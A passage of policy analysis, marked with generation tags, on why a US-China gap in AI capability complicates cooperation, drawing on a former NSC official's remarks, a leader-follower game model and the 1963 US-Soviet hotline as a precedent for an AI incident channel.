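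Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that the size of the gap complicated cooperation, VOA reports. The United States was ahead, he said, but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. He thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve for now, but that talks could still help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

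McGuire's view fits the argument that a follower will resist limits that would keep it behind. Trump's opposition to sharing the American lead also makes the United States unlikely to wait for China to catch up, the way the leader does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. On these accounts, the two countries may be close enough to fear each other but still too far apart for China to see a freeze as fair.

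An incident channel is easier to agree on because neither side has to slow down or reveal how capable its models are. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, when the United States was still far ahead in nuclear weapons, and did not agree to limit long-range missiles until nine years later.
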